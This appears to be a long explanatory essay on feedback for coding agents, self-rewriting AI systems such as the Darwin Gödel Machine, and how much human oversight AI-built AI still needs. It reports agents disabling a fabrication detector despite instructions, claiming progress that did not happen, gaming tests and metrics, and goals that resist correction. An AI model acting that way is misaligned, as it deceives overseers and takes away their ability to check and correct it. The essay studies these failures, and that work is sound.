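Critics objected to the word "laws" because the evidence came from about five systems, with at most about twenty data points. Lehman replied that the laws were an emerging theory, not a statistical result, and admitted that he chose the word partly by intuition. Coding agents may well break two of them. One holds that the rate of useful work on a program stays constant over its life, but the Claude Code team more than doubled its merged changes in one summer. The other holds that each release contains about the same amount of change, because people need time to get familiar with it. Lehman's first law looks safer because it depends on the world, not on who writes the code.

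### What a specification cannot supply

Information theory gives a more general reason for feedback. Call the user's wish W, the specification S and the code C. If the code depends on the wish only through the specification, then

I(W; C) ≤ I(W; S)

where I, the mutual information, measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. This is the data-processing inequality. It means that no amount of work on a specification can add information about what the user wanted. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, apply it to software that a model writes from a description in ordinary language.

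Suppose a shop's head of support wants to offer refunds for 30 days. The 30 days could start at the order or at the delivery, and the refund could be made to the card or in store credit. If the four combinations are equally likely, specifying the one the head of support wants takes two bits of information. The sentence "customers can get their money back on their card for 30 days" gives the refund method but not the start date, so it supplies one bit. A program written from that sentence alone has a one-half chance of matching what the head of support wants, and having a hundred more agents study the sentence for a week would not improve that chance.

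More computation can still help an agent use the information a specification contains. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which contains as much information as the plain text but is useless to a reader until somebody decrypts it. Likewise, an agent that thinks longer may notice that two distant sentences in a specification together rule out the order date.

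The more important limit is that the inequality holds only "in the absence of additional information sources" (*Divergence, Entropy, Information*, 2017). A language model's training is such a source. If four out of five shops count from the delivery, a model that has learned this custom and follows it will be right 80% of the time, even though the specification never mentions it.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models meet requirements that researchers left out of the instructions, using tasks such as giving travel advice and explaining code. The models reliably met 41% of these requirements. They met 71% of those about format but only 23% of those that, like the gift-card rule, apply under certain conditions. Unstated requirements were also almost twice as likely as stated ones to be met much less often by a new version of the model. The models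 tested are now old, and current ones probably guess better.

Models sometimes supply an answer from memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2 included it because it had memorized the release notes of the program it was repairing.

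People discover some preferences only when they see a result. Wagner and colleagues call these latent preferences, and neither training nor a better specification helps with them. The shop, for example, formed an opinion about customers who order three sizes only after refunds doubled.

### External feedback is not always human

The remaining source of feedback is the outside world. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of research on self-improving agents, separates feedback from people, from the environment and from other models. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues that a separate run alone doesn't make a second model's critique external. Unless that model has observed something new, such as a test result, it is working from much the same record as the first. A model from another company may draw on different knowledge, so the distinction isn't perfectly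 sharp.

The delays and costs below are rough estimates for a business like the shop.

| Source | Supplied by | Delay | Main cost | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Machine | Seconds | Almost nothing | Code that cannot run |
| Tests | Machine | Seconds to hours | Writing good ones | Behaviour that differs from what the test's author expected |
| Production measurements | Machine | Minutes to weeks | Logging; real customers meet the faults | Crashes, slow pages, refunds that don't match orders |
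| Experiments on users | Machine, from users' behaviour | Days to weeks | Many users; some get the worse version | Which version changes what people do |
| Complaints | People | Days to months | Staff time; the harm has already happened | Faults that nobody thought to measure |
| Preferences | People | Hours to days | The user's time | What people want, including things they notice only in a draft |
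| Changed goals | People | Unpredictable | The owner's time | That the software should now do something else |

Machines can supply most of the information about whether the software works, often faster than people can. Complaints are slow and one-sided. Customers write in when the button refunds €10 too little, but the shop may never hear about a refund that is €10 too much, whereas a bookkeeping check catches both errors.

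Information about what people want comes mostly from customers and owners rather than engineers. An agent that reads the shop's accounts could notice the doubled refunds within days and propose a fee for returns. But sales may have risen too, and the owner may be happy to pay for the extra parcels.

### Whether models can correct themselves

External feedback takes time and money, but a model may not be able to find its mistakes reliably by rereading its own work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models a question, told them to look for problems in their answers, and then asked again. GPT-4's score on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89% after two. When the researchers used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop, the score rose to 97.5%. This comparison slightly overstates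 the benefit of external feedback, because a model that revises only its wrong answers can't spoil a right one.

Newer models often improve their answers by reviewing them. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 76% to 94% on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only about one point on expert exam questions, where checking an answer is about as hard as finding it. The study didn't include code writing.

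Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found less benefit from revision. Across 29 publicly downloadable models, it lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Zhang's analysis shows why strong models have the most to lose. If revision corrects 40% of wrong answers and spoils 3% of right ones, a model that starts at 60% accuracy gains 16 points and loses about 2, while one that starts at 95% gains 2 points and loses nearly 3.

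New information helps an agent correct its work more than rechecking does. *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy, 2026) tested an agent that wrote text search patterns from English descriptions. With up to four turns, the agent solved 27% of the tasks when it only reconsidered its answer, and 90% when a checker gave it examples that its pattern had wrongly matched or missed. When the feedback reported only an error, it solved 23%. The test had only 30 small tasks, but the result fits the information argument, because each counterexample contains some information about what the user wanted.

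A coding agent can run its code, so it always has some external feedback. But the tests it writes repeat its misreadings of the task, which may be why they seem to matter little. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) told four models to write more or fewer new tests while repairing bugs. The number of bugs each model fixed changed by at most 13 out of 500, which could be due to chance. The agents could still run the program and its existing tests, so the study doesn't show that they would do as well without running anything.

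*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) is the most direct test of how well an agent judges its own progress on an open-ended goal. An agent edited a website to get more signups from simulated users. It claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but signups had stayed the same or fallen in 56% of them.

Park and Choi also compared three ways to decide which edits to keep. Signups started at an average of 33 and ended at 77 when the agent decided for itself, 87 when a stronger model decided after reading the pages and the edits, and 113 when the decision was based on measured signups. The stronger model failed only when the answer depended on what users would do. It made no mistakes on another task, where the goal was a visible list of requirements, such as a form with an email field.

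The experiment probably understates how well the stronger model would do on a real website. The simulated users followed a formula that penalised long pages, so adding a customer's quote reduced signups even though it might persuade real people. A model's knowledge of real people was therefore of little use. Each arrangement also had only three runs.

### Faulty and over-strict tests

External feedback can also be wrong. OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of bug reports that METR used. OpenAI selected tasks that one of its models often failed, and at least 59% of them had serious flaws. In about a third of the 138, the tests checked for details that the description never mentioned. One test required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name failed.

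OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23% to 80% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. This is possible because some tests are too weak rather than too strict, and accept an incomplete fix.

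A company's own tests are by-products of particular changes, much as these were. A faulty test can do more harm in a pipeline than in a benchmark, because it can lead to wrong code and not only a wrong score. Jarmak warns that a wrong expected value can push each revision further from correct behaviour while the agent appears to be making progress. If the shop's old test counts from the order date, code that correctly counts from the delivery will fail it, and the agent may then make the code wrong so that it passes.

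Automatic checks can also pass without checking anything. *From Software Factory to Solution Factory* (2026) describes a pipeline that ignores an agent's claim to have finished and accepts only exit codes, the numbers that programs return to report success or failure. The rule is sensible, but Jarmak points out that some test programs report success when they find no tests to run.

### When the measure replaces the goal

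Even a correct test covers only part of what it is meant to check, and agents can pass it without satisfying the rest. *SpecBench* (2026) measures this on 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. It hides some of the tests from the agent, as StrongDM does with its scenarios. The benchmark measures cheating by the difference between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests, although some of that difference is probably honest error. According to Park and Choi, the difference grows steeply with the length of the task.

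Measurements of real users have the same weakness. Clicks are easier to count than satisfaction, so a team may tell its agents to increase clicks. An agent could do that by making the refund button respond slowly, because customers would press it again. In Park and Choi's experiment, the agent removed the step in which new users confirm their email address. Signups rose, so the rule that relied on the measurement would have kept the edit. The stronger model had rejected it on the grounds that it would only add unverified signups. For a real business, the rise in signups may well have been misleading and the model's decision correct.

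Random variation can look like the effect of a change, even when the measure is good. A shop that averages 40 refunds a day will often have 34 or 46 without any change to the button. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) followed agents that ran machine-learning experiments and used the results to choose the next one. On one task, 60% of the follow-up experiments built on an improvement that wasn't real. Repeating an experiment before acting on its result would catch many of these mistakes, and a machine can do that without human help.

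A machine can also track a second measure that should get worse if the first is misleading, such as complaints alongside clicks. Choosing what to measure is harder to automate. The website's owner could count only confirmed addresses, but somebody first has to decide whether a person who never confirms is a customer.

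## Whether systems that rewrite themselves need people

Suppose the shop's coding agent keeps miscounting days, first for refunds and then for gift cards. An engineer could add a rule to the harness, but the agent could also repair itself, and then improve how it finds its own faults. If each version were better at this than the last, it is unclear what the engineer would still contribute.

### Degrees of self-modification

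A self-modifying system changes its own code, tools or training, or builds its own successor.

| What the system changes | Example | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Its prompts and tools | The shop's agent writes itself a date calculator | The model and the program that runs it |
| Its own code | An agent rewrites the program that controls how it edits files and when it retries | The model |
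| Its own training | A model writes practice tasks, grades its own answers and learns from the grades | The training program and usually the model's design |
| Its successor | A system designs and trains the next model | Possibly nothing |

Systems already routinely change their own prompts and tools. OpenAI's Codex wrote the first version of its own instructions, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an agent that builds itself new tools while it works on a bug. Engineers can read and undo these changes. But training alters the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can review line by line.

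In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) also ask whether a system can change its objective. This is separate from how much of itself it can rewrite, since a system could redesign itself completely and still pursue the goal people gave it. In December 2025, they classed full recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs ever more capable versions of itself, as still theoretical.

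### Good's argument and the Gödel machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for expecting systems that rewrite themselves. He imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

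Good's argument shows that improvement could continue, but not how fast. If every generation were 10% more capable than the last, capability would grow without limit. If the gains were 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, it would level off about 21% above where it started. Good also wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes in full.

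*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes how a self-improving program might work. People write the starting program, one part of which acts in the world while another searches for proofs. They also supply axioms, which are statements about the program's hardware, code and surroundings that it may take for granted, and a utility function, which is a formula that measures success, such as the sum of a robot's rewards over its lifetime.

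The searcher tries out new programs together with possible proofs until it proves that

utility of switching to the new program now > utility of continuing to search

The machine then switches to the new program, which may replace everything, including the searcher. Further searching might find an even better program, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than continuing to search. Schmidhuber therefore calls the switch globally optimal, though it is optimal only if the axioms are true.

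This system is meant to eliminate human effort, and it involves people only once, at the start. It still relies on an outside signal, because it keeps receiving inputs and rewards from the outside world as it runs and can use its observations in proofs.

Some of the proofs would be easy. Doubling the speed of one of the searcher's own subroutines is almost certainly worth the moment it takes. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that giving a coding agent a tool for running tests might help in one setup and confuse the agent in another. Proving that the agent should add the tool would require axioms that describe how a huge language model reacts to the tool in every codebase it might meet, and nobody can write those.

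Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some helpful rewrites because it can't prove they help. Schmidhuber isn't worried, because if no proof exists, "then humans cannot do much either". This seems too pessimistic about people. Engineers routinely find useful changes by trying them out, without proof, and machines can do that too.

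### Trusting a successor

Proof has another problem when a system builds something smarter than itself. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains that an agent can't predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, because if it could, it would already be as smart as the successor. It has to rely on general reasoning, such as "my successor acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, so whatever it does will be safe".

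An agent that must prove its successor safe before rewriting itself faces a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. Suppose the agent and its successor both use the same formal system, T. To trust the successor, the agent has to prove in T that *if T proves an action safe, the action is safe*. Löb's theorem states that T can prove this about a given action only if T can already prove the action safe. The agent would therefore have to check every one of its successor's actions in advance, which general reasoning was supposed to make unnecessary. It can still trust a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each later successor would need a weaker system than the one before it.

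Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for a way around this in *Understanding Trust*. They build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and show that, under certain conditions, such an agent has no reason to prefer modifying itself. However, one proof assumes that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They present the results as sketches, far from practical advice.

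A system's difficulty in approving a smarter successor doesn't give people a special role, because engineers face the same difficulty. An engineer can't predict the successor's actions either, and can't prove that human judgment is sound. Both the engineer and the machine have to rely on evidence, such as the successor's test results.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues built a system that replaces proofs with tests. It starts with an archive containing a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small program with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats five steps:

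1. Choose a parent from the archive. High scores raise an agent's chances and having many children lowers them, but no agent's chance is ever zero.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own test runs and propose one improvement.
3. Have the parent write that improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. Test the child on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. Add the child to the archive if it still runs and can still edit code. Otherwise, discard it.

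A child agent that scores worse than its parent still goes into the archive, because it may contain an idea that proves useful later. The best agent's ancestry included two such drops in score.

The system ran for 80 rounds over about two weeks. The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages. The agents ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores are now only of historical interest. When the researchers had the original agent make all the changes instead, the gains soon tapered off. The agents in the main run had therefore become better at improving agents, at least for a while.

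The system learned to make improvements that an engineer might make, such as replacing part of a file instead of rewriting all of it, and attempting a task several times and picking the best result. These improvements also carried over to other settings. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which its search had never used, so it had not merely adapted to SWE-bench.

In another experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in the model, which sometimes made up a test run, complete with passing results, instead of running the tests. Their code added special markers to the record of every real tool use, so markers in the model's own text meant that it had fabricated the tool use. One agent reduced the fabrication and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the code that added the markers, although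 it had been instructed to leave them alone. It still fabricated tool use, but the code could no longer detect it.

The researchers had hidden the detector from the agents, and found that agents cheated more often when they could see it. But the markers were in code that the agents could edit. Moving them to code the agents couldn't edit would have blocked this trick without a person checking every round, though somebody had to notice it first.

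In these experiments, people chose the model, the benchmark, the rules for the archive and for choosing parents, and the procedure that turned test logs into a proposed improvement, but they did not approve individual changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* leaves changes to the archive and parent rules to future work, partly because searching for better rules could take far more computing.

### Successors that change more of the process

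Later systems have made some of those fixed parts editable.

| System | What it can rewrite | What people fix |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The model, the tests, the choice of parent, the procedure for proposing changes |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Much the same, with a better rule for choosing parents |
| Hyperagents | Also the procedure for proposing changes | The model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of parent |
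| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Also the AI judges that grade the work | The model, the scoring system, the examples for testing the judges |

Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's own score poorly predicts how much its descendants will improve. Their system therefore chooses parents by the success of each agent's whole family. If one agent solves 60% of its tasks but its family averages 40%, and another solves 50% but its family averages 65%, the system favors the second. People still wrote this selection rule. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) changes a different step, basing edits on comparisons between agents.

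In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agent rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements. Their agents gave themselves a permanent memory and began to track their performance. When the researchers moved agents from robotics and paper reviewing to grading Olympiad mathematics, the evolved improvement procedure accounted for nearly all of the benefit. The paper also reports early experiments in which the system changed how it chooses parent agents. It states that none of this yet amounts to unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

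The system in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest, because it also changes how it judges success. In each stage, one AI reviewer grades every coding agent's work while the system tests rival reviewers on a fixed set of code changes that have already been accepted or rejected. If a rival does better on that set, it becomes the reviewer for the next stage, and the system deletes every score that depended on the old one.

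This limits the harm a bad replacement can do. If each reviewer's measured quality is within 2 percentage points of its true quality on the fixed examples, the new reviewer can be at most 4 points worse than the old one. But the guarantee covers only those examples, so a reviewer could do well on them and still misjudge new kinds of code.

The coding agent this search produced solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks in DeepSWE, a recent benchmark, while the agent from a search with fixed evaluation solved 75%. GPT-6 Astra, the model inside both agents, solved 68.8% without an evolved harness. The team also rewarded new reviewers for rejecting work that earlier reviewers had accepted. This makes reviewers stricter, but not necessarily more accurate, since some of that work was presumably fine.

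The evidence is weaker where no test exists. When the system wrote scientific papers, the acceptance rate rose from 21.8% to 40.5%, but a panel of AI agents decided which to accept. For mathematical proofs, the system checked its graders against marks that people had given, so human judgment was still the standard, even though nobody had to grade the new proofs.

### Whether a closed loop degrades

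One argument for keeping people is that a model which learns only from itself will drift or decay. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show how much of it holds up. Suppose a model produces text with probabilities Q, and its successor, with probabilities R, learns to imitate that text. The successor's average error is

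H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

where H(Q) measures how unpredictable the text is and D(Q‖R) measures how far the successor differs from the original. The successor can't change H(Q), and D is smallest, at zero, when R equals Q. The best possible result of pure imitation is therefore an exact copy, which isn't an improvement.

Real successors learn from a limited sample, and rare items drop out of it. In the paper's simplest model, each generation is a sample of N items from the one before. If diversity is measured as the chance that two randomly chosen items differ, each generation loses 1/N of it on average. With 100 items per generation, about 63% of the diversity is lost after 100 generations. With a million items, about 0.01% is lost over the same 100 generations. The model shows that the damage depends on how people (or machines) set up the loop, though it doesn't describe how neural networks train.

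A little outside data can stop the drift. If the share of outside data is 1/2 in the first generation, then 1/3, then 1/4, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 generations, when the share has fallen to 1%. If the share shrinks faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, about half the error never goes away. Zenil and colleagues therefore consider it too strong to claim that every generation needs some fixed minimum of outside data. They also cite research in which models degraded when synthetic data replaced the old data but not when the old data was kept alongside it.

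The outside influence can be a check on the system's output rather than data. A chess program can learn from games against itself because the rules determine who wins. A proof checker can reject a bad proof, and a clock can show that a rewritten program is slower. Such a system may learn entirely from material that no person wrote. Zenil and colleagues write that "the problem is not that humans have left the loop". The loop fails when nothing independent of the model can show that the model is wrong.

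*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) separates this decay from another limit. It argues that self-improvement soon levels off because models can't reliably predict whether a change to themselves will help. Tests and measurements address this weakness as well as the decay, and Iacob and colleagues' search kept improving after the version with fixed evaluation had stalled.

The argument is strongest for open-ended work, where the evaluator has to improve along with the rest of the system. A system that studies an unfamiliar problem may have to decide what to measure before it can test anything. If it invents both the answer and the test, the test may confirm the answer even when it is wrong. A fixed set of human verdicts helps, as in the Red Queen system, but someone has to extend the set when the work moves beyond it. An experiment can sometimes check the answer without a person.

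### Rice's theorem

Another argument relies on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if a property concerns what programs do, such as "never pays a late refund", and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has that property.

No checker can always determine whether a program will ever pay a late refund. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any program X that has nothing to do with refunds ever finishes. We would write a second program that runs X and then pays a late refund. The second program pays a late refund exactly when X finishes, so checking it would show whether X finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every program.

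Turing's theorem limits people as much as machines, so it does not show that a person has to check what a self-modifying system turns itself into. An engineer who could always give the right answer would also be solving the problem Turing proved undecidable, and nothing in the record of human code review suggests that engineers can.

Undecidability matters less in practice than it might seem, because it concerns methods that must work for all possible programs. People and models have proved important properties of particular programs, including the operating system kernel seL4. A merge gate can accept only rewrites that come with a proof, so it doesn't have to decide every case. It will reject some good changes, but a person can't run such a gate any better than a machine can.

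According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), a program that edits itself still can't decide more than its fixed outside resources allow. This limit applies to the Gödel machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine, provided the model and feedback they use stay the same.

### Errors in the goal

Mistakes in the goal are a better reason to keep people involved. Schmidhuber's machine may change its utility function, but only if the change is provably better according to the old function. Suppose the shop tells a self-improving agent to minimise refund payments, and forgets that customers who can't get a refund won't come back. Correcting the goal would mean paying more refunds, which is worse under the old goal, so the agent will pass the mistake on to each successor.

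The mistake also does more damage as the system becomes more capable. An early version might make the refund button smaller, while a later one might discover which customers give up after a second confusing question. *Darwin Gödel Machine* warns that a loop can amplify such problems if its benchmark leaves out something that matters. This can happen partly because the loop favours high-scoring agents as parents. The agent that disabled the detector had a perfect score, so it was a favoured parent, and its children would have inherited the disabled detector.

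Correcting a goal requires information about what people want, which can come from complaints, sales or old emails as well as from a person who takes part in every round. Getting the system to act on that information is harder. An agent that treats its goal as settled could read every complaint and change nothing, so somebody outside the system needs the power to stop it or replace the goal. Among the uses they hope for, Demski and colleagues list an AI system that lets people modify it without resisting.

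*Darwin Gödel Machine* suggests including a part that the system can't modify and that can halt everything else. A machine could do the halting, but it would need its own standard for when to do so, and that standard could contain the same mistake. People therefore still need authority over the goal, even if they rarely use it. This doesn't mean they should approve each rewrite, because they would probably approve a series of small changes, such as making a button slightly smaller each time, without noticing the cumulative effect.

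### People as a brake or as partners

The builders of these systems often describe people as an obstacle. Schmidhuber wanted to remove "the restrictive need for human effort", and *Darwin Gödel Machine* says that human interventions are "tethering the pace of progress". How much delay a person adds depends on when they review the work. The two-week search on SWE-bench ran two rounds at a time, and each pair took about eight hours. If an engineer had needed a working day to approve each of the 40 pairs, the search would have taken roughly ten weeks. Reading only the winning agent's changes might have added a day or two.

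Some people want human involvement because it slows things down. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic, as saying that both companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". A delay that only wastes time in an experiment on coding benchmarks may be worthwhile when the system is training its own successor.

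Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, quote people who see little role for humans. One predicts that AI will colonise the galaxy and adds, "Humans are not going to play a big role there, but that's ok." Others want AI to learn from its own experience, but concede that this leaves fewer chances to intervene and so requires a great deal of trust.

Weston and Foerster instead propose *co-improvement*, in which developers build AI specifically to do research with people. People and AI would choose problems, design experiments and analyse failures together, and developers would measure how well a model collaborates, much as they now measure how well it codes. Weston and Foerster expect this to produce superintelligence faster and more safely than a system that improves alone would.

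The claim that people and AI save time by working together depends on people being good at things that AI is bad at. Weston and Foerster point to earlier breakthroughs, such as the combination of a large labelled image collection with a new kind of neural network, which researchers reached after many attempts and dead ends. But they expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas. Each time it does, working together saves less time, and eventually it may slow the work down. The companies that use AI to build AI are the ones to ask how far this has already gone.

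The safety claim could still hold after that change, since it rests on people having more chances to notice and correct a wrong goal. Those chances help only if people understand what the system is doing, which is why Weston and Foerster want AI to increase human knowledge along the way. They go further and want people to remain a necessary part of all decision-making, but that is a view about how society should work and doesn't follow from the claims about speed or safety.

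Their paper states a position and reports no experiments. Foerster also worked on *Hyperagents*, in which agents improve themselves and people supervise. A fair test would run the same search twice at equal cost, once with and once without a researcher helping to choose which agents to develop, and compare the scores and the number of cheats that got through. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

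## What people still do at companies whose AI builds AI

Companies that use AI to build AI have strong reasons to automate everything they can, so the work their employees still do is a good guide to what is hard to automate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, is the most detailed public account. It divides the work into engineering (such as writing code and overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next). In both, people still set the goals, but Claude increasingly works out how to reach them.

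People at these companies mostly set direction, which means choosing which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to stop. For example, someone at an online shop decides to build a refund button before a better search box, and someone at an AI company decides that an idea deserves another week of experiments.

### Code and code review

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few percent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. People wrote only part of the rest. Other programs produced some of it, and Anthropic can't trace every line.

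In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. If an agent writes 80 lines where an engineer would have written 40, output per engineer doubles on this measure but the program does nothing more. Some of the extra code also does jobs that people used to leave undone. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned anyone to do that, so the fixes were useful but did not save four years of work.

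Kwa, a METR researcher, has based a model of research productivity on the eightfold figure. Anthropic's researchers gave a lower estimate in March, when the median respondent among 130 estimated their output at about four times what it would be without AI. Anthropic suspects that even this is too high. METR (2026) had judged an earlier survey of Anthropic staff to be weak evidence because of its small sample and question framing, and because people are bad at estimating such things.

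Anthropic also measures how often Claude Code succeeds. A separate Claude model reads each session and counts it as a success if Claude Code clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May. This probably reflects real progress, but a user who overlooks a mistake doesn't correct it, so less attentive users would also raise the rate.

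Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on old code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. Engineers had missed all of these bugs, so machine review can add to human review. The test doesn't show that it can replace human review, because it left out the bugs that people had caught. Agents now do much of the reviewing anyway, as on the Claude Code team.

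### A research project run by agents

Claude is strongest when somebody else has set the goal and the way to measure it. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up a program that trains a small AI model, without changing what the program does. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

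The agents had more freedom in a project on weak-to-strong supervision, which asks whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The question matters because people may one day have to supervise models that are smarter than they are. The researchers measured success as

share of the gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak model's score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, a method that got the strong model to 70 would recover half the gap.

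Two researchers recovered 23% of the gap in about a week, while a group of Claude agents recovered 97%. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with each other. They worked a combined 800 hours, about ten times what two people work in a week, but the computing cost only about $18,000, or $22.50 per agent-hour.

People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and Anthropic says setting the direction was the only meaningful role they played. The scoring rules were a large contribution because most research problems don't come with a score, and the agents needed one to tell after each experiment whether they had made progress.

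The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Perhaps some of the agents' methods worked only in the small test setting, which was all the score measured. An agent that optimizes only for its score has no reason to check whether its methods work elsewhere, so somebody has to ask for that check. A person could add it to the scoring rules next time, and agents could then run it themselves.

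### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested judgment more directly. It searched Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, such as pursuing the wrong explanation for a crashing training run. It gave various Claude models each session up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. A separate Claude, which was also given the session's ending, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

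The judge preferred the step proposed by Mythos Preview, the best model, in 64% of cases. Anthropic chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so this result doesn't mean that the model has better judgment than they do. In a second set of 127 moments, where the researcher's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

This kind of selection can have a large effect. Suppose two people each roll a die and the higher number wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Over many rounds, each wins half the time. But if we keep only the rounds in which the first player rolled a 1 or a 2, the second player wins 83% of them.

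| Rounds or moments chosen | Second player's wins with equal dice | How often the judge preferred Claude |
|---|---|---|
| First player or researcher did badly | 83% | 64% (Mythos Preview) |
| First player or researcher did well | 17% | about 20% (several models) |

The exact dice percentages depend on which rounds we keep, so they aren't a target for Claude. But they show that a model exactly as good as the researchers could score well above 50% on the first set and well below 50% on the second.

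The two results together suggest that people were still better in early 2026. If the 64% and 20% held for all decisions, more than two thirds of the researchers' steps would have to be detours for Claude to come out ahead overall, and Anthropic's researchers are surely better than that. This calculation is rough because many real decisions are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and the best model may have done better than 20% on the second set.

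Another problem is that the judge knew how the researcher's step had turned out, but nobody carried out the model's step, so a suggestion could sound sensible even if it would have failed. The judge probably did not simply favour Claude's suggestions, since it usually preferred the researcher's in the second set.

The improvement over time is more informative because every model faced the same 129 moments. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of them, 13 percentage points less than Mythos Preview. With so few moments, that difference has a standard error of roughly six points, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller or larger.

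### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, which tested AI-written fixes with project maintainers, has since examined Anthropic's research more closely. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. It had to request each piece of data, and Anthropic refused a few requests as too sensitive, according to PyTorchKR's Korean-language summary, *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026).

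Outsiders can't check much of the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers speed up.

METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's models used to gain about 15 points a year on it and now gain about 29, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4.

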